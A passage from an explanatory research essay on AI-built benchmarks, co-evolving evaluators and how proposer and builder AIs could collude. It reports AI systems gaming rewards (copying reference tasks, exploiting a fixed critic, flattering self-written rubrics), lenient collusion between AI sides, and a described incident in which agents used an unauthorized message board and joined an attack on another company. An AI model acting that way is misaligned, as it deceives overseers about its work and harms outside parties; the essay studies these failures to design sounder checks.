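An impossible game has a gap of zero, because no hint can help. But if the game is to guess a secret number and the hint contains that number, the gap is as large as possible and the solver learns nothing. Liu, Yu and colleagues therefore forbid hints that reveal the exact answer, although one of their published examples comes close. They also base only 40% of the reward on the gap. The other 60% depends on how often the solver wins without the hint, and is highest when the solver wins 40% to 60% of the time.

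Training on these games raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average on eight separate benchmarks from 50.2 to 58.3. A fixed set of games that GPT-5.5 had written in advance raised it only to 53.0, so it helps if the builder adapts to the solver. When the researchers stopped training the builder and removed its memory of earlier games, the average fell to 40.5, well below the starting score. All these figures are slightly inflated because the researchers used the same eight benchmarks to pick the best version from each run.

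Even with the full reward, near the end of training the solver won between 20% and 80% of the time on only about a third of the games. The builder also depended on outside documents for ideas. Without them, it wrote the same maze game 41 times in a row.

Other builders have found ways to earn a reward without writing better tasks. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewarded its builder for tasks that would push the solver's training in the same direction as a set of reference tasks. The builder learned to copy the reference tasks when it could see them, and an extra reward for novelty reduced the copying. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes tasks that look varied but exercise the same reasoning skill. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) found that a builder's reward can rise steadily while its tasks degenerate, so a referee can't rely on the reward to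 judge how well a builder is doing.

Checking which tasks enter training may matter more than the choice of reward. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested seven combinations of rewards and checks on each of two kinds of task. In both kinds, a solver had to predict the output of a short program. Without a check on the builder's tasks, training collapsed permanently regardless of the reward.

### How AutoBenchmark works

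In AutoBenchmark, an agent running Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model builds benchmarks that test other research agents. AutoBenchmark favors the benchmark on which the solver scores lowest, so its goal is in effect 1 − p. It relies on a series of checks to stop the builder from getting low scores with bad tasks.

The agent first decides what ability to measure, compares at least three designs and saves copies of its sources. It then writes ten tasks, each with instructions, files, grading criteria and a reference solution. It can search the web, but it can't run solvers or test its own benchmark.

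Next, the system runs the reference solution in the real task environment and grades it with the real grader. If the solution scores below 0.9, the agent has to repair the task. This catches missing files and broken graders, but it doesn't show that the expected answer is correct, because the same agent wrote the solution and the grading criteria. It might not catch a guess-the-number task either, since the reference solution could just print the number.

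Two solvers, Muse Spark 1.1 itself and a smaller model called Muse Glimmer, then attempt each task once, with up to 24 hours per task. If an attempt fails because a machine crashed, the system repeats it so that unreliable servers don't make the benchmark look harder than it is.

Five AI judges review the benchmark separately, each on one criterion:

- **Construct validity:** the benchmark measures the ability it is said to measure.
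- **Correctness:** the tasks, answers and scoring contain no errors or leaks.
- **Feasibility:** a stronger agent could solve the tasks with the evidence supplied.
- **Usefulness:** progress on the benchmark would carry over to real scientific work.
- **Overall:** the design is good enough to publish and has no serious flaws.

Each judge must cite at least three specific pieces of evidence. Judges can't search the web to fill gaps in the builder's sources, so a claim they can't check counts against the benchmark.

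The system repeats this cycle ten times. Each new version starts from the checkpoint, the version with the lowest Muse Spark score among those that passed all five judges. Another judge compares each revision with the checkpoint and assesses whether an independent author would have made the same changes without seeing the solvers' answers. This should make it harder for the builder to tailor the tasks to one model's mistakes, for example by keeping only the photographs that a model trained with the new loss gets wrong.

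Two more solvers attempt the benchmark, but the builder never sees their results. Nemotron, a 30-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, attempts every version of the benchmark, and Claude Opus 5 attempts only the final one. If the builder had found tasks that were hard only for Meta's models, these two would do much better than those models.

### What people added

Li and colleagues varied how much direction the agent got from people. In one run it got none and chose its own subject. In others a person gave it a single sentence about what to test, or a detailed specification with hand-picked sources. The directed runs produced two benchmarks. Rebuttal Bench tests whether a model can tell if a scientist's reply answers a reviewer's criticism, and Graveyard Bench tests whether a model avoids proposing ideas that earlier research has refuted. The two outside solvers scored as follows on the final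 versions:

| Benchmark | Human direction | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own choice | None | 80 | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench | One sentence | 81 | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench | Detailed | 39.1 | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench | One sentence | 75.4 | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench | Detailed | 52 | 84.4 |

The unaided benchmark was saturated as soon as it was finished, with a score of 98.0. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* estimates that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that people wrote in 2023, lasted about two years before leading models saturated it. But GPQA was expensive because many experts reviewed each question, and they tried one another's questions to check that, for example, physicists found the chemistry hard.

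One sentence of direction made little difference on Rebuttal Bench, where Nemotron scored a point higher than on the agent's own benchmark. Detailed direction made both benchmarks much harder for Nemotron. The agent got the instructions and the sources together, so it isn't clear how much each added to the difficulty.

The gap between a strong model's score and a weak one's measures how well each benchmark separates them, although the builder was not selecting for this. On Rebuttal Bench, Opus 5 led Nemotron by 2 points in the one-sentence version and by 27 in the detailed version. On Graveyard Bench, its lead grew from 15 points to 32. The unaided benchmark separated them by 18 points, more than either one-sentence version did. Detailed direction therefore seems to make benchmarks both harder and better at separating models, whereas one sentence of direction at most made them harder.

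The judges caught problems that could not be seen from the scores alone. On the unaided run, Muse Spark scored 100 on each of the first three versions, although the first version failed all five criteria and the third failed two. In one benchmark, notes in the supposedly neutral evidence files gave away the answers. In another, a source that was meant to be a textbook chapter was a copy of a university home page.

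The judges also rejected some benchmarks that looked good. The fifth version of the detailed Rebuttal Bench had the lowest Muse Spark score so far, 47.4, but it failed on feasibility. The agent went back to the third version, and by the eighth it had reached a score of 43.5 and passed all five judges. An agent guided only by the scores would have built on the faulty fifth version.

A third benchmark, SilentTrain Bench, asks solvers to fix bugs that make a model train badly without producing an error message. The agent had a detailed specification from the start, but after five versions Muse Spark still scored above 92. Li and colleagues then split the run in two. One copy continued alone, while the other got advice from a person: give the solver a job that takes several hours, use complete code repositories instead of excerpts, and grade the repair by testing how the code behaves. These are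 the scores on the best version from each copy:

| Solver | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1 | 64.2 |
| Muse Glimmer | 85.6 | 54.2 |
| Nemotron | 83.8 | 48.8 |

The advice was entirely about how to build the tasks, since the agent already knew what to measure. The agent lacked some useful advice, but that advice is general enough to include in any builder's starting instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that a person has to supervise every run.

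### How far to trust the result

Each benchmark had only ten tasks, and each solver tried each task once. If the tasks were pass or fail, a score of 65.9 would have a standard error of 15 points. Partial credit probably makes the real standard error smaller, but Opus 5's drop from 90.7 to 84.4 on Graveyard Bench could easily be luck. The large drops on Rebuttal Bench are more convincing, especially because every solver's score fell.

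There was also only one unaided run, and the agent chose its own subject. Comparing that run with Rebuttal Bench therefore can't separate the effect of human direction from the effect of the subject. In another unaided run, the agent might have picked a subject in which hard tasks are easier to write. Comparing one sentence of direction with detailed direction is fairer, because the subject stays the same.

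A larger concern is that Muse Spark 1.1 built the benchmarks, attempted them, graded the answers and served as all five judges. If it gets something wrong, the same mistake could pass through every check. The outside solvers can show that a benchmark is hard for other models too, but a wrong answer key would also lower their scores.

The published sample tasks give some reason to worry. In one from Rebuttal Bench, a reviewer of a neuroscience paper had asked for several pieces of evidence, and the authors supplied only weaker substitutes for some of them. The reviewer nevertheless wrote "I am already satisfied by their answers". The answer key lists two of the three concerns as partly resolved and the third as unresolved, and solvers are told not to treat the reviewer's satisfaction as proof. The key may well be right, but an AI has overruled the expert who raised the concerns. Some of the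 low scores on this benchmark could reflect reasonable disagreement with the key.

The Graveyard Bench sample has a more obvious problem. Li and colleagues say that the tasks ask for new ideas without naming the refuted one, but the sample names it (giving farming households lockable boxes for pesticides, to prevent poisonings) and includes the trial that found no significant benefit. This tests whether a model can read a trial report, which is a different and probably easier skill than proposing new ideas. If this version passed review, the judge for construct validity missed a basic mismatch.

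Independent auditors could help with such mistakes. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) presents a tool in which language models compare a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment, and human experts then decide whether the problems the models find are real. The tool in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) audited 168 existing benchmarks using the same instructions for each. A referee could run a tool like these on the builder's tests, preferably with a model from a different company.

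### Surprising rankings and expected ones

AutoBenchmark selects for difficulty, but an earlier system also paid for surprise. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, had GPT-4 propose topics, write questions about them and keep the topic with the highest score:

score = novelty + difficulty + 10 × separation

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model. Separation is the average distance between each model's accuracy and the mean. Novelty is one minus the rank correlation between the models' actual accuracies and those predicted from earlier benchmarks, so a benchmark that ranks the models exactly as predicted has a novelty of zero.

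Suppose three models score 80%, 60% and 40% on a test. Difficulty is 0.2 and separation is 0.133, so the test gets 1.53 before novelty is counted. An impossible test has a difficulty of 1 and no separation, so it gets 1. But if the models score 65%, 60% and 55%, the sound test gets 0.68, less than the impossible one. The formula ranks a sound test above an impossible one only when the models' scores are far enough apart.

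Li, Kaiyom and colleagues used another protection, which was to give GPT-4 resources that the solvers lacked. It wrote factual questions from Wikipedia articles and calculated math answers with code, so it could write questions with reliable answers that it might not have been able to answer unaided. They also required the topics to be important, which for factual subjects meant a Wikipedia article with at least 500,000 views. A run cost about $15.

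The resulting benchmarks were 22% harder on average than human-built ones, and they ranked models less predictably. Gemini Pro, for example, averaged sixth place on existing economics tests but came sixteenth on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. Paid annotators found errors in about 5% of the answers, at the upper end of the range for human-built datasets. The questions could also be clumsy, and one published example, about carbon in buried sediment, is too garbled to answer without seeing its source.

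Rewarding novelty is risky because mistakes also produce surprising rankings. During AutoBencher's search, each topic had only 50 questions, so a model with a true accuracy of 60% could easily score seven points higher or lower by chance. Choosing the best of up to 40 topics would favor those whose results benefited most from chance. AutoBencher wrote a larger set of questions on the winning topic, which should remove much of that luck but wouldn't remove a tendency to write wrong answers.

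*Benchmark Factory* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. Its agent builds tests from a software team's own code and checks whether they correctly rank a series of models whose relative strength is already known. Tests that passed this check also ranked other systems as expected, and deliberately broken tests failed it. Experts rated the tasks 2.3 out of 3 on average, and the most common fault was instructions that left out something the solver needed.

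The two approaches can be combined in a contest between a proposer and a builder. The referee shouldn't reward the builder for either ranking of the old and new losses, because the contest is meant to settle that ranking. It can first test the builder's photographs on models whose ranking is hardly in doubt, such as the same model trained on a tenth, half and all of the data. If these models score in the wrong order, the photographs are probably faulty or too few. If they score in the right order, the referee can use the photographs to compare the two losses and accept the result even if it is surprising.

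This check wouldn't catch a dataset artifact such as the blue water behind the boats, because a model trained on more photographs may only be better at detecting blue. The referee would still need to run a blind test.

### Good solvers aren't always good builders

Two unrelated projects, both called BenchBench, suggest that the model best at solving tasks is often not the best at writing them.

Strange Loop Canon's *Introducing BenchBench*, a blog post from May 2026, describes an experiment in which models had to create benchmarks for one another. Each model read a report on existing benchmarks and then proposed one that leading models would find hard but could still solve. Models that failed saw what had gone wrong and tried again. Only GPT-5.2 succeeded. Its benchmark gives the solver a set of travel expenses, including duplicates and cancelled receipts, and asks for the total reimbursement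 in cents.

GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but its own benchmarks often turned into simple checklists. Claude Opus wrote elegant puzzles that were too easy. Gemini 3.5 Flash built better benchmarks than Claude Opus 4.6 but was a worse solver. The post gives no scores and doesn't say how many tasks each model wrote, so these comparisons are better treated as anecdotal rather than as a ranking.

In a larger study, *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), six models wrote most of the roughly 16,700 questions, and two more contributed in one subject. The questions covered computer science, mathematics, medicine and understanding other people's thoughts. At least ten models then answered them. The correlation between skill at answering questions and skill at building benchmarks was 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none.

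The researchers also measured how well each question discriminated, meaning how closely getting it right went with doing well overall. Builders that wrote more broken questions tended to write less discriminating ones, even after the researchers removed the broken ones (correlation −0.62). This fits the idea that many of the questions that looked hard were only unclear, but it is weak evidence. With just six builders, a correlation that strong arises by chance nearly one time in five. Without GPT-5-mini, which had the fewest broken questions and the most discriminating ones, the correlation shrinks to about −0.15.

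Newer models may be better builders, and Li and colleagues expect the need for human direction to change as models improve. For now, a referee should probably choose a builder by having it write some sample tests and checking them, rather than by its scores as a solver. The sample tests should cover the same subject as the contest, because the ranking of builders in Zheng and colleagues' study changed between subjects.

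## Replacing the evaluator while the research goes on

Even the best builder's tests become less reliable with repeated use, so the referee will eventually need a new test. But scores on the new test can't be compared with scores on the old one. In the earlier example, the new loss scored 90% on the original photographs and 84% on the builder's fresh ones. If a later method scored 87% on the fresh photographs, it would be three points better than the new loss but would rank below it on a leaderboard that still listed the 90%.

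An AI judge also becomes less reliable as a model trains against it. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) describes training a language model against a critic, a second model that estimates how well an attempt is going. When the critic stayed fixed, the language model learned to exploit it within a few hundred updates, and starting with a better critic didn't help.

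Letting the evaluator change freely causes a different failure. *DecoEvo* (2026) compares systems for answering health questions, including some that keep rewriting the rubric used to grade the answers. One of these ended up scoring 89.1 under its own latest rubric, but its score under the official rubric had peaked earlier and was falling. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) changed a model's reward along with the model. An early gain on held-out problems disappeared by the sixth round and never carried over to a second benchmark.

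### Freezing, replacing and erasing

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* gives the most detailed answer so far. Its name combines the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that species must keep adapting because their competitors do, with the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change will help. The paper's system, built by a team from Cambridge, NVIDIA and elsewhere, uses test scores instead of proofs.

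The search starts from one workspace of code, which contains an agent that does the task (such as writing programs), an evaluator that judges the results, and a meta-agent that edits all the code, including its own. Each edit produces a new workspace, and the system keeps them all in a family tree. It alternates between editing a promising workspace and testing an existing one. It chooses which to edit using the pooled success rate of each workspace and its descendants, because an agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do.

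The system divides the search into epochs. One frozen evaluator does all the judging during an epoch, so the scores within it are comparable. Meanwhile, the edits produce new versions of the evaluator, which the system tests on a ground-truth anchor. For the paper reviewer, the anchor was 100 papers with known decisions, half accepted and half rejected. At the end of the epoch, the evaluator with the best anchor score takes over, but the old one stays if there is a tie.

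After a replacement, the system erases every score that the old evaluator influenced. It keeps results from ordinary software tests. It also keeps the papers and programs, so the new evaluator can judge them without anyone producing them again.

This rescoring would take a lot of computation if evaluators changed all the time, so the system considers replacements only at checkpoints, after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. Even if it rescored everything at every checkpoint, the total would stay below twice the number of evaluations. For a run of 12,288 evaluations, that is fewer than 25,000 rescorings, compared with about 75 million if it rescored everything after each evaluation.

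In a control run that kept the old scores, new evaluators barely changed the ranking of the agents. Erasing them let each new evaluator reorder the ranking permanently, although the best line of descent survived. The evidence that erasure also leads to better evaluators is weak. In a smaller experiment on papers, the best reviewer got 95.0% of its anchor papers right with erasure and 92.9% without, with margins of error of about ten points. Replacing the reviewer mattered more than erasing the scores. A reviewer that never changed got 78.2% right, and by the end it was accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so it could no longer tell a better writer from a worse one.

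### Choosing an evaluator on limited evidence

A challenger that has judged only a few anchor papers may simply have been lucky. The system therefore ranks candidates by a deliberately pessimistic score:

cautious score = 5th percentile of Beta(1 + right, 1 + wrong)

The Beta distribution describes which accuracies are plausible after a given number of right and wrong answers, and the 5th percentile is close to the bottom of that range. A reviewer with 9 right out of 10 gets a cautious score of about 0.64. One with 80 right out of 100 is less accurate but wins with a score of about 0.73, because its accuracy is based on more answers.

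The system can still pick the wrong candidate, but there is a limit to how wrong it can be. Let a candidate's true score be its accuracy on the whole anchor, and suppose that every estimate is within η of the true score. The winner's true score is then at most η below its estimate. Its estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the best candidate, which is at most η below that candidate's true score. Adding the two errors gives

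winner's true score ≥ best true score − 2η

If η is three points, a reviewer with a true accuracy of 80% and one with a true accuracy of 74% could both have an estimate of 77%. The system might then choose the worse one and lose six points. Because the old evaluator is always one of the candidates, replacing it can't reduce accuracy by more than 2η either. This limit is weak early in a search, when η can be large. A reviewer that gets its first five papers right has a cautious score of only 0.61, whatever its true accuracy.

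If every candidate has judged the whole anchor, η is effectively zero, and each replacement must get at least one more item right than the last. An anchor of 100 items then allows at most 100 replacements. But this guarantee applies only to those 100 items. If a reviewer got 80 of them right, the estimate of its accuracy on new papers has a standard error of four percentage points. Comparing many challengers on the same anchor also risks the overfitting seen on leaderboards. The system guards against this by never showing the meta-agent the anchor results that decide replacements, and the researchers kept separate data for the final evaluation.

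### Results against a fixed evaluator

The main baseline uses the same kind of search but never replaces its evaluator. These are the scores of the best agents from each search:

| Task | Measure | Fixed evaluator | Changing evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Held-out programming tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot | Held-out programming tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Writing papers | Average acceptance by four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
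| Writing proofs | Average grade out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |

On the two programming benchmarks, the changing evaluator was an AI code reviewer that supplemented the benchmark's own tests. DeepSWE has only 28 held-out tasks. The coder evolved with the changing evaluator solved 23 of them (82.1%), and the coder evolved with a fixed evaluator solved 21 (75.0%). When both could reason for longer on each task, the lead was two tasks at the medium setting and one at the high setting. GPT-6 Astra, the model both coders were built on, solved 68.8% without any evolved code, so about half of the total improvement came from the search with a fixed evaluator.

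Better reviewing also seems unlikely to have produced the extra two tasks. The system replaced its code reviewer 11 times on DeepSWE, but made only three of those replacements before it generated the winning coder. Every reviewer it had used by then accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests, so their verdicts did very little to guide the search. The gain may have come more from luck, or from improvements in code that the coder and the reviewer shared.

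The last reviewer had by far the best anchor score and was the first to separate working patches from failing ones. On 337 patches that an earlier reviewer had also judged, it accepted 19% of the failing patches, down from 85%, but also only 47% of the working ones, down from 89%. Its accuracy, averaged over working and failing patches, was 64%, compared with 52% for the earlier reviewer and 50% for guessing. Improvement on the anchor did carry over to the search, but this took most of the run.

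Another experiment changed the tasks instead of the judge, which makes it the closest of these comparisons to benchmark building. Agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. Five searches scored the reward functions only on walking, while five others added an obstacle partway through and later widened it. The held-out task was jumping. All five searches with the obstacle produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of the five without it. This is the only comparison here with repeated searches, but there were so few that the difference could easily be chance. People set the obstacle schedule in advance, so no AI had to design a harder test.

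The largest gain was in writing papers. Each writer produced 100 papers from the titles and abstracts of existing ones. Changing the evaluator during the search raised the average acceptance rate from 21.8% to 38.8% with a similar amount of searching to the baseline, and a search about five times as long reached 40.5%. One of the four reviewers came from the same search as the winning writers, but excluding it hardly changes the gain, since the other three accepted 25.7% of the baseline's papers and 43.7% of the best writer's.

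A larger problem is that no person read the papers, and all four reviewers ran on GPT-5.5, the same model as the writers. The reviewers also disagreed widely, with one accepting 5% of the best writer's papers and another accepting 86%. The writers don't appear to have run any experiments, so a higher acceptance rate probably reflects more convincing prose rather than better research. A method proposer that improved this way would be harder to check without being more useful.

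The proof results are weaker still. The best evolved prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, ahead of the fixed-evaluator search and a hand-built Olympiad prover, which averaged 4.07. But the standard errors are above 0.4, and one of the three graders had evolved alongside the winning prover. Without that grader, the evolved prover averages 4.03 and the hand-built one 4.08. The co-evolved grader gave full marks to 60% of the evolved prover's proofs, while the other two gave full marks to 40% and 45%. All three gave full marks to 55% of the hand-built prover's proofs. Zong and colleagues recommend testing co-evolving systems with evaluators that took no part in the search, which here removes the advantage over the hand-built prover. The evolved prover still beats the fixed-evaluator search, which averages 3.60 on the two independent graders.

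In *who evaluates the evaluator*, a plain-language account of the project, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe these as early results from short runs. They expect the benefits to build up over longer searches but had not yet tested this at scale. *The Red Queen hypothesis*, a University of Cambridge news item, also calls the work preliminary.

### Reviewers that favored AI papers

In the paper experiment, the anchor contained only human papers, so a reviewer could score well on it while being far too lenient with AI papers. The best reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted 45% of the human papers in a held-out set, but 64% of the papers by the writer from its own search (1.42 times the human rate) and 86% of those by the best evolved writer (1.91 times).

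The researchers added what they call an adversarial pool. After each replacement, the system collects the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted, and rewards the next generation of reviewers for rejecting them:

score = ½ × accuracy on accepted human papers + ¼ × accuracy on rejected human papers + ¼ × share of the pool rejected

A reviewer that rejected everything would score 0 + ¼ + ¼ = 0.5, the same as one that accepted everything. To score higher, a reviewer has to keep recognizing good human papers. The reviewer that won under this rule required a clear contribution, sound methods and claims backed by evidence, and its instructions included a warning against being "swayed by fluent writing alone". It accepted 32% of the human papers and between 29% and 31% of the evolved writers' papers.

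The new reviewer judged 80% of the human papers correctly, compared with 84% for the one it replaced and 88% for the best reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search. It did worse mainly because it rejected more good papers. People had accepted half of the 100 test papers, so these figures imply that the new reviewer accepted 31 of the 50 good papers and one of the 50 bad ones. Its predecessor had accepted 38 good papers and four bad ones.

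Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the AI papers are as good as the human ones, and nobody checked whether they were. If the AI papers reported experiments that were never run, the right acceptance rate would be close to zero. If some of them were sound, the rule penalized reviewers for correctly accepting them, because it treats every paper in the pool as one to reject. In a contest between proposer and builder, the referee could avoid this by limiting the pool to claims that an earlier evaluator accepted and a later experiment refuted.

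### Training the checker alongside the worker

Other projects use different ways to tie a changing evaluator to known answers. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to write both programs and unit tests, which check whether a program gives the right output for a given input. For each problem, the model wrote 16 programs and 16 tests. The researchers counted a program as correct if it passed every test in a separate set known to be right.

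The model's reward for writing a program was the number of known tests the program passed. Its reward for writing a test depended on how the test treated the correct and incorrect programs:

- If every correct program passes the test, the reward is the number of incorrect programs that fail it.
- If any correct program fails the test, the penalty is the number of incorrect programs that pass it.

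Suppose ten of the programs are correct and six are not. A test that passes all ten correct programs and fails four of the six incorrect ones scores 4. A test that fails one correct program and passes five incorrect ones scores −5. A test that every program passes scores 0, as does one that every program fails. A referee could reward a benchmark builder in much the same way.

Training improved the two models' tests much more than their programs. Averaged over five benchmarks, the models wrote correct tests 37.8 percentage points more often. Their programs improved by 5.3 points, and by 9.0 points when the model wrote 16 programs and chose the one that passed the most of its own tests. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler reward, given for any test that all the correct programs passed. Under that reward, incorrect programs passed 42.2% of the valid tests, compared with 36.5% under the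 full reward, because the simpler reward did less to encourage demanding tests.

This method doesn't need to erase anything, since the model learns from new programs and tests at every step and old scores don't build up. But it depends on known tests even more than the Red Queen system depends on its anchor, because every training reward uses them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, tried to build an evaluator with very little ground truth. Their evaluator is a collection of small detectors, each for one kind of flaw. A search adds, changes and removes detectors until their combined verdict agrees with a reference set of ten items. A second reference set, not used in the search, serves as an audit. Agents that improved against this evaluator on programming, database queries and report writing gained 88% to 110% as much as they did with the true answers or, where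 there were none, with the best available rubric.

Ten items would be a remarkably small requirement, but these tasks are narrow and have flaws that a small detector can spot, and a false research claim may have no such flaw. When Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards that tied the evaluator to the reference items, it became a detector that no longer measured anything useful. Even with the safeguards, the agents learned to exploit the rubric for reports. An independent judge caught this, and adding one detector fixed it.

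### What a referee could borrow

Epochs and erasure would be easy to use in the contest. The referee could keep one set of photographs for a fixed number of submissions, then switch to the builder's next set and rerun the leading methods on it. If the referee has saved the trained models, it can test them on the new photographs without retraining them, as the Red Queen system rejudges saved papers.

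Finding an anchor is much harder. The paper reviewers could learn from decisions people had already made, but few claims about machine-learning methods have been retested carefully enough to settle them. An AI builder may also have memorized the famous cases in training. An anchor can only reward an evaluator for noticing what the anchor already measures. Iacob and colleagues accept this limit and suggest using the anchor as a guardrail, with other objectives (such as the adversarial pool) to push the evaluator further.

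An anchor can also become outdated as the methods change. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) reports that an evaluator improved more when trained on the current model's answers than on an earlier model's, and that further training on the old answers could make it worse. A referee should therefore add recent claims to the anchor as people settle them, and retest the current evaluator and its challengers on the enlarged set before comparing them.

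Some items should stay unchanged when the evaluator is replaced. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of items that people have labelled. Because the items and labels never change, a lasting shift in the scores must come from the judge. The check is useful even during an epoch, when the evaluator is supposed to be frozen, because a company can update the underlying model without telling anyone.

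A referee should not copy the Red Queen system's shared workspace. On DeepSWE, 83% of the accepted code edits changed code that the coder and the reviewer both used, or changed both roles at once. On Polyglot, 90% changed shared code. Sharing code makes the search more efficient, because one edit can improve both roles. But when the reviewer's job is to catch the coder's mistakes, a single edit can also introduce a mistake and hide it from the reviewer.

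## How the two sides could collude

Two AIs with separate code can still make the same mistake, and they can also let a bad result pass because doing so benefits them. Suppose the referee reviews a hundred rounds of the photograph contest and finds that the builder hardly ever refuted a claim. The proposer may have become careful, but there are three worse explanations.

The two AIs may have explicitly agreed, in messages, to go easy on each other. They may have become lenient without exchanging messages, each going easy because the other does. Or they may share a blind spot. If both AIs recognize boats by the water around them, the builder won't include a photo of a boat on a trailer, even if it is trying to win. A shared blind spot also lets bad results through, though it isn't strictly collusion, because neither side gains from it.

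Agents have already coordinated explicitly. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and about 700 took part in an attack on another company's systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop it, perhaps because the agents that found the board were already misbehaving. A referee that controls and records every channel between the two sides has a fair chance of noticing an explicit agreement, but tacit leniency and shared blind spots leave no messages to find.

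### What the two sides could gain

In a strictly zero-sum contest, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so no arrangement can benefit both. If the proposer gains five points when the builder lets a claim pass, the builder loses five.

The scoring rule suggested earlier for the photograph contest isn't zero-sum, though it looks adversarial. When the builder exposes the exaggerated ten-point claim, the proposer earns two points for the gain that survives and loses eight for the rest, while the builder earns eight, for a combined total of two. If the builder stays silent, the proposer keeps all ten points and the builder gets nothing, for a total of ten. In a single round, the builder has no reason to give up its eight points. But if the two AIs swap roles every round, each earns ten points over two rounds if both stay silent as builder, and only two if both expose the exaggeration.

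The referee could make the contest zero-sum by always giving the builder the negative of the proposer's score. But this would double the builder's reward for a false refutation. For each point the builder takes off a claim, the proposer loses one point of credit and receives one point of penalty, so the builder would gain two points.

Even when the score is zero-sum, leniency can benefit both sides, because they may care about other things. People may approve of a project that announces a steady stream of improvements, and stop funding one that keeps refuting itself. Both sides also save money if the builder skips the 5,000 new photographs and the proposer doesn't check the builder's labels.

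### When leniency can last

A side that goes easy on its opponent can still be tempted to turn strict and collect the points. Whether it does depends on what happens in later rounds. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use a standard model of this problem for firms that set prices. Each player cooperates until somebody breaks ranks, and then nobody ever cooperates again. Applied to the contest, the model needs four quantities:

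- c is what a side earns per round while both are lenient.
- d is what it earns in the round when it turns strict and the other side is still lenient.
- n is what it earns per round once both are strict.
- δ (delta) is how much the next round counts compared with this one, from 0 to 1. It can also stand for the chance that the same two sides will meet again.

The dilemma arises when d is larger than c and c is larger than n. A side that stays lenient earns c + δc + δ²c and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). A side that turns strict earns d once and n from then on, for a total of d + δn/(1 − δ). Staying lenient is at least as good when

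δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − n)

With d = 10, c = 7 and n = 3, the threshold is 3/7, or about 0.43. If δ is 0.5, leniency is worth 14 in total and turning strict is worth 13. If δ is 0.4, leniency is worth about 11.7 and turning strict is worth 12. Two AIs that expect to face each other for hundreds of rounds would have a δ far above the threshold.

The condition shows when leniency can last, but not whether it will start. Two strict sides also have no reason to change, because a side that goes easy alone only loses points. Both AIs would have to become lenient, which may seem unlikely if they can't exchange messages.

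### Prices that rise without an agreement

Pricing experiments suggest that collusion is possible. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had two simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program could choose among 15 prices and stored only the last price each side had charged. It learned by trial and error which price was most profitable in each situation. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

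The programs learned to charge more than competing firms would. Depending on the settings, they earned between 70% and 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The programs also cooperated less when future profits counted for less: lowering δ from 0.95 to 0.35 reduced the extra profit from over 80% of the maximum to 16%. The formula above gives a threshold for δ of about 0.40 in this market.

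One objection is that the programs learned very slowly. In a typical setting, they took about 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years at one price change an hour. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) adds that programs don't keep prices high if they experiment enough, and that there is little evidence firms use this kind of program. But *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which collusion seems to have developed within a couple of years after pricing software spread.

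A more basic objection is that punishment may not be what kept prices high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs and found the same high prices and the same apparent punishment. But the "punishment" also followed when they forced a program to raise its price, which would not help deter price cuts. They then calculated that the best possible response to each program would have earned, on average, 17.5% more than the program's partner was earning. In all but one pair, at least one program could have done better. The high prices had lasted because neither program tried the more profitable strategy. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes earlier work in which programs with too little memory to threaten anyone still reached high prices if they explored too little. According to *Learning to Charge More*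 (2025), economists call this spurious collusion, and reserve "genuine" for high prices that depend on rewards and punishments.

*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes a passage pointing out that the distinction makes little difference to customers, who pay the high price either way. It matters more to a referee, because the two cases need different remedies. If a builder tests leniently because it expects retaliation, the referee has to change the rewards. If it does so because it has never tried anything else, the referee could order a thorough test every few rounds, and the builder would learn that thorough tests earn it a higher reward.

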